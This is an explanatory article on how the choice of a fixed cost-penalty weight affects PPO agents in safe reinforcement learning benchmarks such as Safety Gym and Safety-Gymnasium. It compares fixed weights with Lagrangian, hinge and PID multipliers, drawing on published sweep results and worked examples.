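# Fixed cost penalties in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks: how much the choice of weight matters

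## Cost limits, penalty weights and the benchmarks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as a robot driving into a danger zone or a running robot exceeding a speed limit. The agent must earn reward while keeping its cost under a limit set by a designer. Researchers have proposed dozens of algorithms for this. The simplest multiplies the cost by a fixed weight, λ, subtracts the result from the reward and trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the difference. If λ is too small, the agent ignores the hazards, and if it is too large, the agent may learn to do nothing. How much this matters in practice depends on how wide the range of good weights is and how much it shifts from one problem to the next.

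### A point robot, some goals and some hazards

PointGoal1, a typical task, comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot environments. A small robot moves on a flat floor, using one actuator to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal circle, which moves to a new place each time the robot enters it. The floor also has circular hazards, which the robot can drive through without any physical effect.

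The environment gives reward for moving towards the goal and more for reaching it. It separately assigns a cost of 1 for each time step the robot spends inside a hazard. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new layout, so the robot cannot memorize a route. The usual cost limit, d, is 25, so the robot may spend an average of 25 steps per episode in hazards.

A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions: it takes in the robot's sensor readings and gives out a probability for each possible action. Write J_R(π) for the policy's return, meaning the expected sum of rewards over an episode, and J_C(π) for the expected sum of costs. The formal problem is then

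maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the limit applies to the average cost per episode, so nine episodes without any cost and one with 250 steps in hazards meet a limit of 25 exactly. A hard constraint is stricter because it must hold in every episode or at every step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They mention stricter variants, such as a limit on the probability of a bad episode or a separate limit for each state, but use the average in their experiments.

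The usual learning algorithm in these experiments is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. In each round of training, the agent runs its current policy for tens of thousands of steps. A second neural network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each state, and an action's advantage is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. PPO then makes high-advantage actions more probable while keeping the new policy close to the old one. OmniSafe's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the aim as the largest improvement the data allow without a step so large that performance collapses.

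Plain PPO does not include cost in its objective. In tests by the developers of OmniSafe, a code library for safe reinforcement learning, it reached a return of 25.4 on PointGoal1 with 55.7 hazard steps per episode, more than twice the limit.

### Three objectives

There are three common ways to bring the cost into what PPO maximizes. The first fixes the weight before training and leaves it alone:

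J_R(π) − λ·J_C(π), with λ constant.

PPO with this objective is called PPOCost. The objective does not include the cost limit d, so the designer has to use trial and error to find a λ for which the trained policy's average cost equals d. This value is the best fixed weight, λ*.

A Lagrangian method keeps the same penalty but lets the weight move during training. It looks for

the maximum over π, and the minimum over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d).

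For any given λ, the extra term λd is a constant, so the best policy is the same as under a fixed weight of that size. The difference is that the algorithm chooses λ, by minimizing the objective over it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the part of the objective that involves the multiplier as λ(d − c) for a policy with average cost c, which is linear in λ. If the cost is under the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0, and if the cost is over the limit, a larger λ always lowers the objective. Practical algorithms therefore move the multiplier in small steps, up after a violation and down otherwise, using update rules covered in a section below. PPO with a learned multiplier is called PPO-Lagrangian.

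The third objective penalizes only the excess over the limit:

J_R(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d).

This is a hinge penalty with weight κ, and penalized PPO (P3O) uses it. If both weights are 0.5 and the limit is 25, a policy with cost 40 gets a penalty of 20 under a fixed weight and 7.5 under the hinge. At cost 25 the penalties are 12.5 and 0, and at cost 10 they are 5 and 0. Unlike the hinge, a fixed weight still rewards the agent for reducing cost after it has met the limit, so the agent will give up return for more safety than the limit requires.

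### The suites

Safety Gym combines three robots (Point, a two-wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo) with three tasks: reaching goals, pressing the right button, and pushing a box to a target. Each combination has three levels, with no unsafe elements at level 0, some at level 1 and many at level 2, so 18 environments have constraints. Depending on the task, the unsafe events include entering hazards, touching fragile vases or pillars, colliding with moving objects and pressing the wrong button. Ray and colleagues combine them into one signal that is 1 on any step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise.

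They trained each agent with three random seeds, using 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. For each run, they reported the average return, the average episode cost, and the average cost per step over all of training, which captures the harm the agent did while learning. To compare tasks, they divided each figure by the corresponding figure for unconstrained PPO. Their violation score is the excess over the limit, max(0, J_C − d), divided by PPO's excess, so it has the same form as the hinge penalty.

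Across the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian kept 24% of PPO's return and cut the violation to 2.6% of PPO's. On the six Doggo environments it had almost no return. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which computes a new penalty coefficient at every update, kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of its violation. Acting safely in these tasks meant giving up much of the return, at least with the algorithms of 2019.

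Safety Gym depended on a software interface to its physics simulator that received no updates after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt Safety Gym on current software. They kept its three robots and added a racing car, an ant and more tasks. In the velocity tasks, bodies such as an ant, a half-cheetah or a humanoid earn reward for moving fast and incur cost for breaking a speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* also changed the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop the robots from shaking, so PointGoal1 scores from the old and new suites are not strictly comparable.

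The same paper introduced SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and tested them on 54 environments. Its tables divide return by PPO's return and cost by the limit of 25, so any cost above 1 is a violation. Unconstrained PPO exceeded the limit on every single-agent task in the main table, with costs ranging from 1.3 to 38 times the limit.

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger code library from the same group at Peking University. The library classes PPO-Lagrangian as a "primal-dual" method and P3O as a "penalty function" method. Its results page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, gives raw returns and costs after 10 million steps, again at a cost limit of 25.

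These libraries give noticeably different results even for the same algorithm and task. For PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, Ji, Zhang and colleagues measured 47% of PPO's return at an average cost of 37.5 with SafePO, and 66% at a cost of about 19 with OpenAI's original code. OmniSafe's figures work out to 51% at a cost of 25.8. Changing the code base was enough to move the agent's average cost from one side of the limit to the other, so any claim that a weight is slightly too low or too high has to take this variation into account.

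The limit of 25 is a convention. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set it to 0 on Safety Gym tasks, and the Lagrangian methods became unstable in training and could not reach a reasonable reward. Researchers still use both the convention and the suites. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a new algorithm, reports tests on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with PPO-Lagrangian and P3O among its baselines.

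None of the Safety Gym paper, the Safety-Gymnasium paper's tables and OmniSafe's on-policy results includes PPO with a fixed cost penalty, the simplest method in the field. Evidence about it therefore has to come from outside these standard tables.

### Why the Safety Gym paper argues for constraints

Ray and colleagues left out the fixed penalty on principle, arguing that nobody can work out the right weight in advance. A designer knows what safety level is wanted (25 hazard steps, say), but no formula turns that level into a weight that can be checked before running the learning algorithm. If the weight is too low, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too high, the agent may fail to learn anything. OpenAI described the alternative at the time of the release, in a passage that Packt quoted: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

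They also object that even if a fixed weight yields a safe final policy, it doesn't guarantee safety during training, when a real robot could hurt someone. For both problems they cite experiments from 2017 and 2018, one set of them by Achiam and co-workers.

Ray and colleagues also write that there is generally a point past which lowering the cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. A cost limit expresses that point directly, which a weighted sum cannot do. They also conjecture that a separate constraint transfers better between tasks, since "do not strike a human" applies to a robot whatever it is building, while a single blended reward has to be redone for each job.

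The argument about shape seems right, but it favors the hinge penalty as much as a learned multiplier. The argument about training is a weaker reason to prefer learned multipliers than it seems, because they start small. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page gives a starting multiplier of 0.001, so the agent begins with almost no penalty and meets a serious one only after it has violated the limit for a while. A fixed weight, by contrast, applies from the first step. Ray and colleagues concede the general point that agents trained with standard algorithms of this kind have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

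The remaining claim, that the weight cannot be known in advance, is true of exact values. How much this matters depends on how close the weight has to be to the best value. If any weight within a factor of ten gives a good policy, a rough guess and one or two corrections will be enough, but if the weight has to be right to within 10%, the designer faces a long search for every new task. Ray and colleagues ran no fixed-weight agents, so their experiments cannot show which is the case.

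### How wide the workable range can be

An invented example shows what the tolerance depends on. Suppose training on the goal task can produce only four policies. One never moves, with cost 0 and return 0. A cautious one takes wide detours, with cost 10 and return 12. A third cuts a few corners, with cost 25 and return 24. A reckless one drives straight at every goal, with cost 60 and return 27. If the cost limit is 25, the designer wants the policy that cuts a few corners.

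An agent with a fixed weight picks whichever policy has the highest return minus λ times cost. The corner-cutting policy beats the reckless one when 24 − 25λ > 27 − 60λ, which means λ > 3/35, or about 0.086. It beats the cautious one when 24 − 25λ > 12 − 10λ, which means λ < 0.8. It beats standing still for any λ below 0.96, so the agent picks it when λ is between about 0.086 and 0.8. The same comparisons give the ranges for the other policies.

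| Policy | Cost | Return | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | above 1.2 |
| Cautious | 10 | 12 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Cuts a few corners | 25 | 24 | 0.086 to 0.8 |
| Reckless | 60 | 27 | below 0.086 |

The workable range is the set of fixed weights that keep the cost within the limit and bring the return close to the best achievable within it. With a limit of 25, it runs from 0.086 to 0.8, a factor of about nine. If the limit drops to 10, with the same four policies, the target becomes the cautious policy and the range shrinks to 0.8 to 1.2, a factor of 1.5. None of the weights that worked before would then work. A designer who tried 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7 with the limit at 25 would get the same policy each time and might reasonably conclude that the weight hardly matters.

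The range can also vanish, for example if many policies are available and return is always exactly 0.8 times cost. The penalized objective is then (0.8 − λ) times cost, so every λ below 0.8 selects the highest-cost policy and every λ above 0.8 selects the idle one. At exactly 0.8 all policies tie, and the objective does not favor a cost of 25 over any other.

Sometimes no fixed weight selects the best single policy within the cost limit. Suppose there are only three policies: idle, a middle one with cost 25 and return 10, and a reckless one with cost 60 and return 27. The middle policy beats the idle one only if λ is below 0.4, and it beats the reckless one only if λ is above about 0.49, so no weight selects it, even though it has the highest return within the limit. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a similar problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*,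 where no weighted combination of the signals produces the desired optimal policy. They point out that classical Lagrangian methods also fail on it, because they can only optimize a weighted combination.

All of these cases depend on the return–cost frontier F(c), the highest return that any policy achieves at cost c. An agent with a fixed weight λ maximizes F(c) − λc. If the frontier is smooth and flattens as cost rises, the maximum lies where the slope F′(c) equals λ. For the agent to stop at the limit d, the weight must therefore be λ* = F′(d), which is the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost would allow.

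The range of workable weights depends on how sharply the frontier's slope changes around the cost limit. In the four-policy example, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.086 at a corner at cost 25, and any weight between those two values works. A smooth curve leaves a much narrower range. Let the frontier be F(c) = 5√c, which gives a return of 25 and a slope of 0.5 at the limit. If the designer will accept 90% of the best return, or 22.5, the cost can be as low as 20.25, where the slope is 0.556. The weight must then lie between 0.5 and 0.556, and the top of that range is only 11% above the bottom. A weight of 1 would halve the return to 12.5, while a weight of 0.25 would raise the cost to 100, four times the limit.

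Both curves look ordinary, and a designer cannot know beforehand which kind a task has without sweeping the weight, as the next section describes. The calculations also assume that training finds the best policy for each weight, and PPO often does not. Early in training, a robot that has not learned to reach goals incurs cost and earns almost no reward, so a heavy penalty may teach it to stand still before it learns that moving can earn reward. This probably lowers the upper end of the range.

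Unlike a fixed weight, the hinge penalty works in each of these examples for any κ above a threshold. With four policies, the threshold for selecting the one at the limit is 0.086. It is 0.8 on the straight-line frontier, where no fixed weight works, and about 0.49 with the poor-bargain policy. The section on penalized PPO covers the theorem behind this pattern and what happens to the pattern in training.

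### What a given weight means

λ* is a slope, so its units are return per unit of cost. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the objective becomes 10·J_R − λ·J_C, which is ten times J_R − (λ/10)·J_C. The old weight now acts like one a tenth its size, so λ* has to rise tenfold to produce the same policy, even though the task and its dangers haven't changed. In the four-policy example, the range moves from 0.086–0.8 to 0.86–8. Multiplying the costs by ten instead divides λ* by ten.

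Reward scales differ greatly across these benchmarks, as the OmniSafe results show. The last column below is PPO-Lagrangian's loss in return relative to PPO, divided by its reduction in cost.

| Task | PPO return | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost | Return lost per unit of cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 27.0 | 152.5 | 4.6 | 20.8 | 0.17 |
| PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 | 25.8 | 0.42 |
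| AntVelocity | 5,978 | 958 | 3,262 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 6,922 | 919 | 2,946 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

These ratios are only rough estimates of λ*. They average the slope over a long stretch of the frontier, and on a curve that flattens out, the slope at the limit is steeper than the average beyond it. The trained policies also may not lie on the frontier. On PointGoal1, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older relative of PPO, earned 18.5 at a cost of 23.0, well ahead of PPO-Lagrangian. Even so, the ratios in the last column differ by a factor of up to about 25, so one raw weight is unlikely to suit all four tasks.

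The code that turns rewards into policy updates can hide this problem or leave it exposed, and OmniSafe includes both kinds. One kind uses a setting called the penalty coefficient, which is 0 by default. When a user sets it, the program subtracts the coefficient times the cost from the raw reward at every step before computing advantages. If standardization is on, the program then subtracts the mean of the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. Because reward and cost are already combined into one number, the division changes the size of the update but not the trade-off. The coefficient is the fixed weight in the textbook formula, and multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies λ* by ten.

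PPO-Lagrangian takes the other route. It computes separate advantages for reward and for cost, A_R and A_C, using a separate critic for each. With standardizing on, OmniSafe centers the reward advantages and divides them by their standard deviation, σ_R, but it only centers the cost advantages, despite a comment in the code describing the same treatment for both. The PPO-Lagrangian code then combines the two as

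(A_R − λ·A_C) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the update from growing with the multiplier but leaves the ratio of reward weight to cost weight at 1 to λ. At λ = 1, reward and cost each get half the weight, and at λ = 9, cost gets nine tenths.

Dividing by σ_R makes the effective penalty weight depend on the scale of the reward advantages. Up to an overall factor, A_R/σ_R − λ·A_C is the same as A_R − (λσ_R)·A_C, so the weight in raw units is λσ_R. A λ of 1 acts as a raw weight of 0.5 when the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and as a raw weight of 20 when their standard deviation is 20. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies σ_R by ten, so the two changes cancel and λ* stays the same. The cost advantages are not divided by their standard deviation, so multiplying the costs by ten still divides λ* by ten.

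Standardizing therefore makes it more plausible that one value of λ could work for both a goal task with returns around 25 and a running task with returns in the thousands. But the program recomputes σ_R for every batch, so a fixed λ is constant only in standardized units. The equivalent raw weight drifts as the spread of the advantages changes during training, and the final policy need not be the one that any single raw weight would select.

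Another option is to rescale the rewards. SafePO's developers found that normalizing the robot's observations consistently helped, but normalizing rewards did not always beat leaving them alone, particularly on the Hopper and Walker2d velocity tasks. For learned multipliers, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a technique that makes training insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost, with the stated aim of making the method easier to tune.

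## Wide sweeps of the weight in Safety-Gymnasium

The standard tables leave out the fixed weight, but a group at Leiden University has since tested it in thousands of training runs. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) kept λ constant during each run, tried 25 values per task, and compared the results with learned multipliers. They posted the first version in October 2025 and a much larger second version, under a new title, in March 2026. The second version also changes what λ multiplies, so the same value of λ means something different in each version.

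### The first sweep

The first version covers four level-1 tasks with the Point robot. Goal, Button and Push are the Safety Gym tasks described earlier. In Circle, the robot earns reward for driving around a ring and incurs cost for straying past a boundary. The researchers picked 25 weights by hand for each task, starting at 0, which is plain PPO. The highest weight was 2 on Circle, 7.5 on Goal and 8 on Button. They used OmniSafe to train ten seeds per weight for 10 million steps.

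They then plotted return and cost against λ, smoothed the two curves and called the result a λ-profile. λ* is the weight at which the cost curve crosses the limit of 25. The workable range starts at λ* and extends upwards until the loss of return is no longer tolerable. Spoor and colleagues conclude that only weights close to λ* give a high return, that λ* varies across tasks, and that there is no general intuition for finding it.

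In these first results, return is almost linear in cost, so each unit of cost the agent avoids lowers its return by roughly the same amount. This is the difficult case from the earlier example, where return was always 0.8 times cost and there was no workable range of weights.

The problem from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues mentioned earlier is of the same kind and can be checked by hand. A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and should spend the rest at the base. Flipping a coin at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose the requirements are replaced with a reward of 1 for each step at the base and w for each step at a site. If w is above 1, the robot should stay at a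 site forever. If w is below 1, it should return to the base at every opportunity, so it spends only half its time at the two sites combined instead of the required two thirds. If w is exactly 1, every step earns the same reward and all policies tie, including the coin flip. Setting different rewards for the two sites only makes the robot ignore one of them.

The measured profiles decline over a range of weights instead of dropping sharply at one. Averaging over seeds may explain part of this. If six of ten seeds are reckless at a given weight and four are nearly idle, their mean lies in between. Training may also stop before the policy has fully adapted to its weight, and smoothing rounds off any remaining step. On a nearly straight frontier, λ* therefore probably depends a good deal on training length and settings as well as on the task.

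The first version also compares λ* with a multiplier learned by gradient ascent, the small upward and downward steps described earlier. The learned multiplier ended at about the same return and cost as the best fixed weight on Circle and Goal, and did better on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to training taking a very different course when the penalty changes during it.

The straight frontier suggests a second reason. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that an agent whose multiplier keeps adjusting while it acts will meet its requirements in the long run, with nearly optimal reward, even in problems where stopping the process would not leave a single good policy. The figures for the learned multiplier are averages over the last 5% of training, while λ is still changing, so they describe a succession of policies and may benefit from mixing policies in the same way.

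### Eight tasks and two limits

The second version adds four velocity tasks, with Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant bodies. It replaces the hand-picked weights with the same 25 values for every task, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 10, so that each is about a fifth larger than the one before. Each weight again has ten seeds, now trained for 35 million steps.

Spoor and colleagues read λ* off each smoothed profile at two cost limits. For each limit, they then trained ten seeds with the weight fixed at λ*, ten with a gradient-ascent multiplier and ten with a second kind of learned multiplier. In total, the experiments took 2,480 runs at about 23 processor-core hours each. The best fixed weights were as follows.

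| Task | λ* at limit 10 | λ* at limit 25 | λ* at limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.07 | 0.80 | |
| Goal | 4.67 | 2.31 | |
| Button | 7.95 | 4.33 | |
| Push | 2.24 | 0.73 | |
| Hopper | | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant | | 1.28 | 0.61 |

At the usual limit of 25, λ* ranges from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button, a sixfold difference between two tasks that use the same robot. The range is much narrower on the four velocity tasks, from 1.11 to 1.70. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 raises λ* by a third on Circle, roughly doubles it on Goal and Button, and triples it on Push. Raising the limit sixteenfold only halves λ* on three of the velocity tasks.

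The value of 0.07 for Hopper at limit 400 looks wrong. The smallest weight in the sweep was 0.1, so 0.07 must be an extrapolation or a misprint. The other fifteen values still span a factor of 15.

Button has the highest λ* here, well above every velocity task. This is also surprising, because rough estimates from OmniSafe's published results, in raw units of return per unit of cost, are lowest for Button (0.17) and highest for HalfCheetah (4.3).

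### What a fixed weight means after rescaling

The reversal comes at least partly from a change to the training update. A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the neural network's parameters so that some objective rises fastest, and its length measures how steeply the objective rises. With an ordinary fixed penalty, PPO follows ∇J_R − λ∇J_C, the gradient of return minus λ times the gradient of cost. In the second version it follows

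∇J_R − λβ∇J_C, where β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖.

The factor β rescales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient before λ multiplies it, so the two have equal length at λ = 1. If every reward grows tenfold, so does β, and the same λ keeps the same balance between reward and cost. The balance also stays the same if every cost grows tenfold, a change that OmniSafe's standardized advantages do not correct for.

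Stooke and colleagues tested their technique, mentioned earlier, on PointGoal1 with all rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three runs learned very differently without β and almost identically with it.

Because of the scaling, the penalty drifts during training even when λ is fixed, possibly by a large factor. The raw weight on the cost is λβ, and the program keeps re-estimating β as a moving average. Suppose λ is 2. If the reward gradient is four times as long as the cost gradient early in training, the raw weight is 8. If the robot later masters the task and the cost gradient becomes twice as long as the reward gradient, the raw weight falls to 1.

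At a policy on the return–cost frontier, no small change can raise return without raising cost, so the two gradients point in the same direction. The factor β also gives them the same length, so β∇J_C equals ∇J_R and the whole update reduces to (1 − λ)∇J_R. Anywhere on the frontier, the agent moves towards more return and more cost if λ is below 1, and towards less of both if λ is above 1. Given exact gradients, no value of the scaled λ makes the agent settle at a chosen cost, because λ only determines the direction of movement, which reverses at 1. This explains the remark by Stooke and colleagues that their scaling "encourages" a λ* of 1.

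The velocity tasks behave similarly. Retraining Ant at λ = 0.61 gave a mean cost of 506, while retraining it at λ = 1.28 gave 0.5. The mean cost for Walker2d fell from 410 at λ = 0.53 to 3.0 at λ = 1.19, and for HalfCheetah from 284 at λ = 0.79 to 4.8 at λ = 1.70. In each case, the cost drops below a limit of 25 as the weight rises from below 1 to above it.

The navigation tasks fit the pattern less well, since Goal and Button need weights of 2.31 and 4.33 to bring cost down to 25. One possible reason is that the program estimates both gradients from samples, and noise makes an estimated gradient longer than the true one. Contacts with randomly placed hazards may give a noisier cost signal than running speed does. β would then be too small, and λ would have to exceed 1 to compensate. On Push, where the robot earns little reward at any weight, the reward gradient may be noisier than the cost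 gradient, which would pull λ* below 1.

Whatever the cause, these λ* values don't measure how much return one unit of cost is worth. Subtracting 2.31 times the cost from the raw reward on PointGoal1 would be a different experiment. The first version, which lacks the scaling, is closer to that penalty, but it also ran on OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code, presumably with the multiplier frozen, so λ probably still weighted cost against standardized advantages rather than the raw reward.

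That code's division by 1 + λ, which Stooke and colleagues also use, changes the path of training too. The effect is greatest at the top of a sweep, where at λ = 10 the reward gradient is scaled down to an eleventh of its size. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes the division as a tuned heuristic without theoretical support and removes it from the baselines in its comparison.

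### How far the weight can miss

Retraining at two weights per task gives two unsmoothed points on each profile. On Goal, λ = 2.31 produced a return of 23.8 at a cost of 25.5, and λ = 4.67 produced a return of 5.8 at a cost of 8.5. Doubling the weight therefore reduced the return by about three quarters. If return falls linearly between these two points, it is 10% lower at a weight of about 2.6, which is about 13% above λ*. That margin is close to the 11% for the smooth invented curve in the previous section. It is also smaller than the one-fifth gap between neighboring weights in the sweep, so the entire workable range on Goal could fit between two of the 25 values.

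Push and Button are at least as sensitive to the weight over the range tested. On Push, raising the weight from 0.73 to 2.24 cut the return from 5.0 to 0.9. On Button, raising it from 4.33 to 7.95 cut the return from 3.8 to 0.3, while the cost fell only from 14.1 to 11.4. At a return of 0.3 the robot hardly presses any buttons, so the "best" weight for a cost limit of 10 is only the point where the smoothed cost curve crosses the limit.

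In Circle, by contrast, raising λ by a third, from 0.80 to 1.07, lowered the return only from 45.2 to 43.4 and the cost from 4.8 to 3.9. Both policies had costs far below 25, so weights somewhat below 0.80 would probably also work at that limit.

A guess within a factor of two of λ* may be good enough on Circle, but on Goal it will either exceed the limit or lose most of the return. The range of workable weights can be even narrower in harder problems. In a task with several cooperating agents and two multipliers, *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports that only 7 of 414 fixed pairs produced feasible behavior.

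### The shape of the frontier and the choice of limit

The second version also plots each trained policy's return against its cost, giving an empirical frontier for each task. Where the frontier is steep, a slightly stricter cost limit greatly reduces return, and Spoor and colleagues call such a region restrictive. The shapes differ widely. One frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. Button's has a fairly constant slope, like the straight lines in the first version. Hopper's is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300.

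A fixed weight works poorly on a frontier shaped like Hopper's. Where a frontier steepens again as cost rises, no fixed weight selects the policies near the bend, because a policy on one side or the other always scores better, as in the earlier example with three policies. The limit of 400 lies beyond that bend, which may be why Hopper is the setting where the published λ* falls outside the sweep. On Hopper and Push, a higher weight also gives a slightly higher return over small stretches, which Spoor and colleagues suspect is an effect of smoothing over seeds that differ a lot.

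With the gradient-ascent multiplier, the effect of the cost limit on return differed greatly between tasks. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 left the return on Circle at about 42 but cut the return on Goal from 22.8 to 6.6. On Walker2d, raising the limit from 25 to 400 increased the return by only 9%.

The Goal results fall close to the invented line on which return was 0.8 times cost. The six results, from three methods at two limits, have costs from 8.5 to 30.8 and returns of 0.68 to 0.93 per unit of cost. The line cannot continue much further, because unconstrained PPO in OmniSafe's tables had a return of only 25.4 at a cost of 55.7. Those PPO runs were shorter, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a bend near a cost of 30. If so, the conventional limit of 25 is just below the bend, on the straight part of the line, where fixed weights work worst. A slightly looser limit would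 be at the bend, where in principle a wide range of raw weights selects the same policy.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at several limits per task, and list limits for each of the eight tasks from both the steep and flat parts of its frontier. They note that a steep region is not necessarily harder to learn in. Testing at several limits matters more for a fixed weight than for other methods, because a fixed weight has to be found again for each new limit, whereas a learned multiplier takes the limit as an input.

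### Tuned weights against learned multipliers

The comparison in the second version gives the fixed weight every chance. It uses the λ* that 250 training runs per task had identified, against learned multipliers with one setting each. The gradient-ascent rule starts at λ = 1 and after each round of training updates

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.035·(J_C − d)).

The other learned multiplier follows a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) rule, a standard type of feedback controller. It can respond to the current excess over the limit and to how fast the cost is rising, as well as to the accumulated excess.

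The table gives the mean return over ten seeds at the end of training, with the mean cost in brackets, marked "over" where it exceeds the limit.

| Task and limit | Fixed λ* | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5, over) |
| Button, 10 | 0.3 (11.4, over) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6, over) |
| Push, 10 | 0.9 (11.9, over) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7, over) |
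| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5, over) | 22.8 (25.5, over) | 24.7 (30.8, over) |
| Button, 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7, over) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Push, 25 | 5.0 (28.1, over) | 4.4 (25.4, over) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6, over) |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8, over) |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
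| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8, over) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 (429, over) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334 (410, over) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418, over) |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 (506, over) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) |

The mean cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 settings for the fixed weight, 4 for gradient ascent and 7 for PID. Several of these costs were only slightly over, such as 25.5 against a limit of 25. If costs up to 5% over the limit are allowed, the counts fall to 5, 2 and 6. Among methods that stayed within the limit, gradient ascent had the highest return in seven settings, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. On Goal with a limit of 25, no method stayed within the limit.

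Gradient ascent was the most accurate of the three. Its worst overshoot was 11%, on Ant, and its mean cost ended between 19.9 and 27.8 on every task with a limit of 25. With the fixed weight, the cost was far below the limit on six of those eight tasks, at 4.8 on Circle, 14.1 on Button and between 0.5 and 6.3 on the velocity tasks. It exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks with a limit of 400.

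Spoor and colleagues attribute the deviations to smoothing. This is plausible because the cost curve drops steeply around λ* on the velocity tasks, so a small error in where the smoothed line crosses 25 can leave the retrained policy with a cost of 3. Since λ* is interpolated, a second round of tuning around it would probably have brought these low costs closer to the limit of 25. The table therefore understates how well fixed weights can perform. It also shows how far a policy can miss the limit when a designer runs a 25-point sweep with ten seeds and relies on the crossing point.

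Much of the fixed weight's disadvantage comes from landing away from the cost limit rather than from a worse trade-off between return and cost. On Button at a limit of 25, gradient ascent reached a return of 5.6 against the fixed weight's 3.8, but it also incurred almost twice the cost and broke the limit. Linear interpolation between gradient ascent's results at the two limits gives a return of about 2.2 at a cost of 14.1, the fixed-weight policy's cost, so that policy looks no worse for the cost it incurred. The fixed weight beat gradient ascent on both return and cost on Circle at 25 and on HalfCheetah at both limits. These results agree with the remark by Spoor and colleagues that the retrained policies lie close to the empirical frontier even when they miss the limit.

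The fixed weight failed on Ant at a limit of 25. Its final mean return was −2,602, compared with over 3,300 for both learned multipliers. Returns varied enormously between seeds, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

The first version's finding that learned multipliers beat λ* on Button and Push only partly holds. Gradient ascent still earned more reward than λ* on Button, but it exceeded the cost limit. On Push it earned less than λ*, and both slightly exceeded the limit. Only the PID multiplier now beats λ* on both tasks while staying within the limit.

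PID's failures are harder to interpret. Its mean cost was 27.5 on Goal, against a limit of 10, and 15.6 on Button. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the first version for the claim that PID updates frequently fail to outperform gradient ascent. The second version tested only one PID setting, with proportional and integral coefficients of 0.0001 and no derivative term, whereas Stooke and colleagues, who introduced the method, mostly used proportional coefficients of 0.25 and 1.

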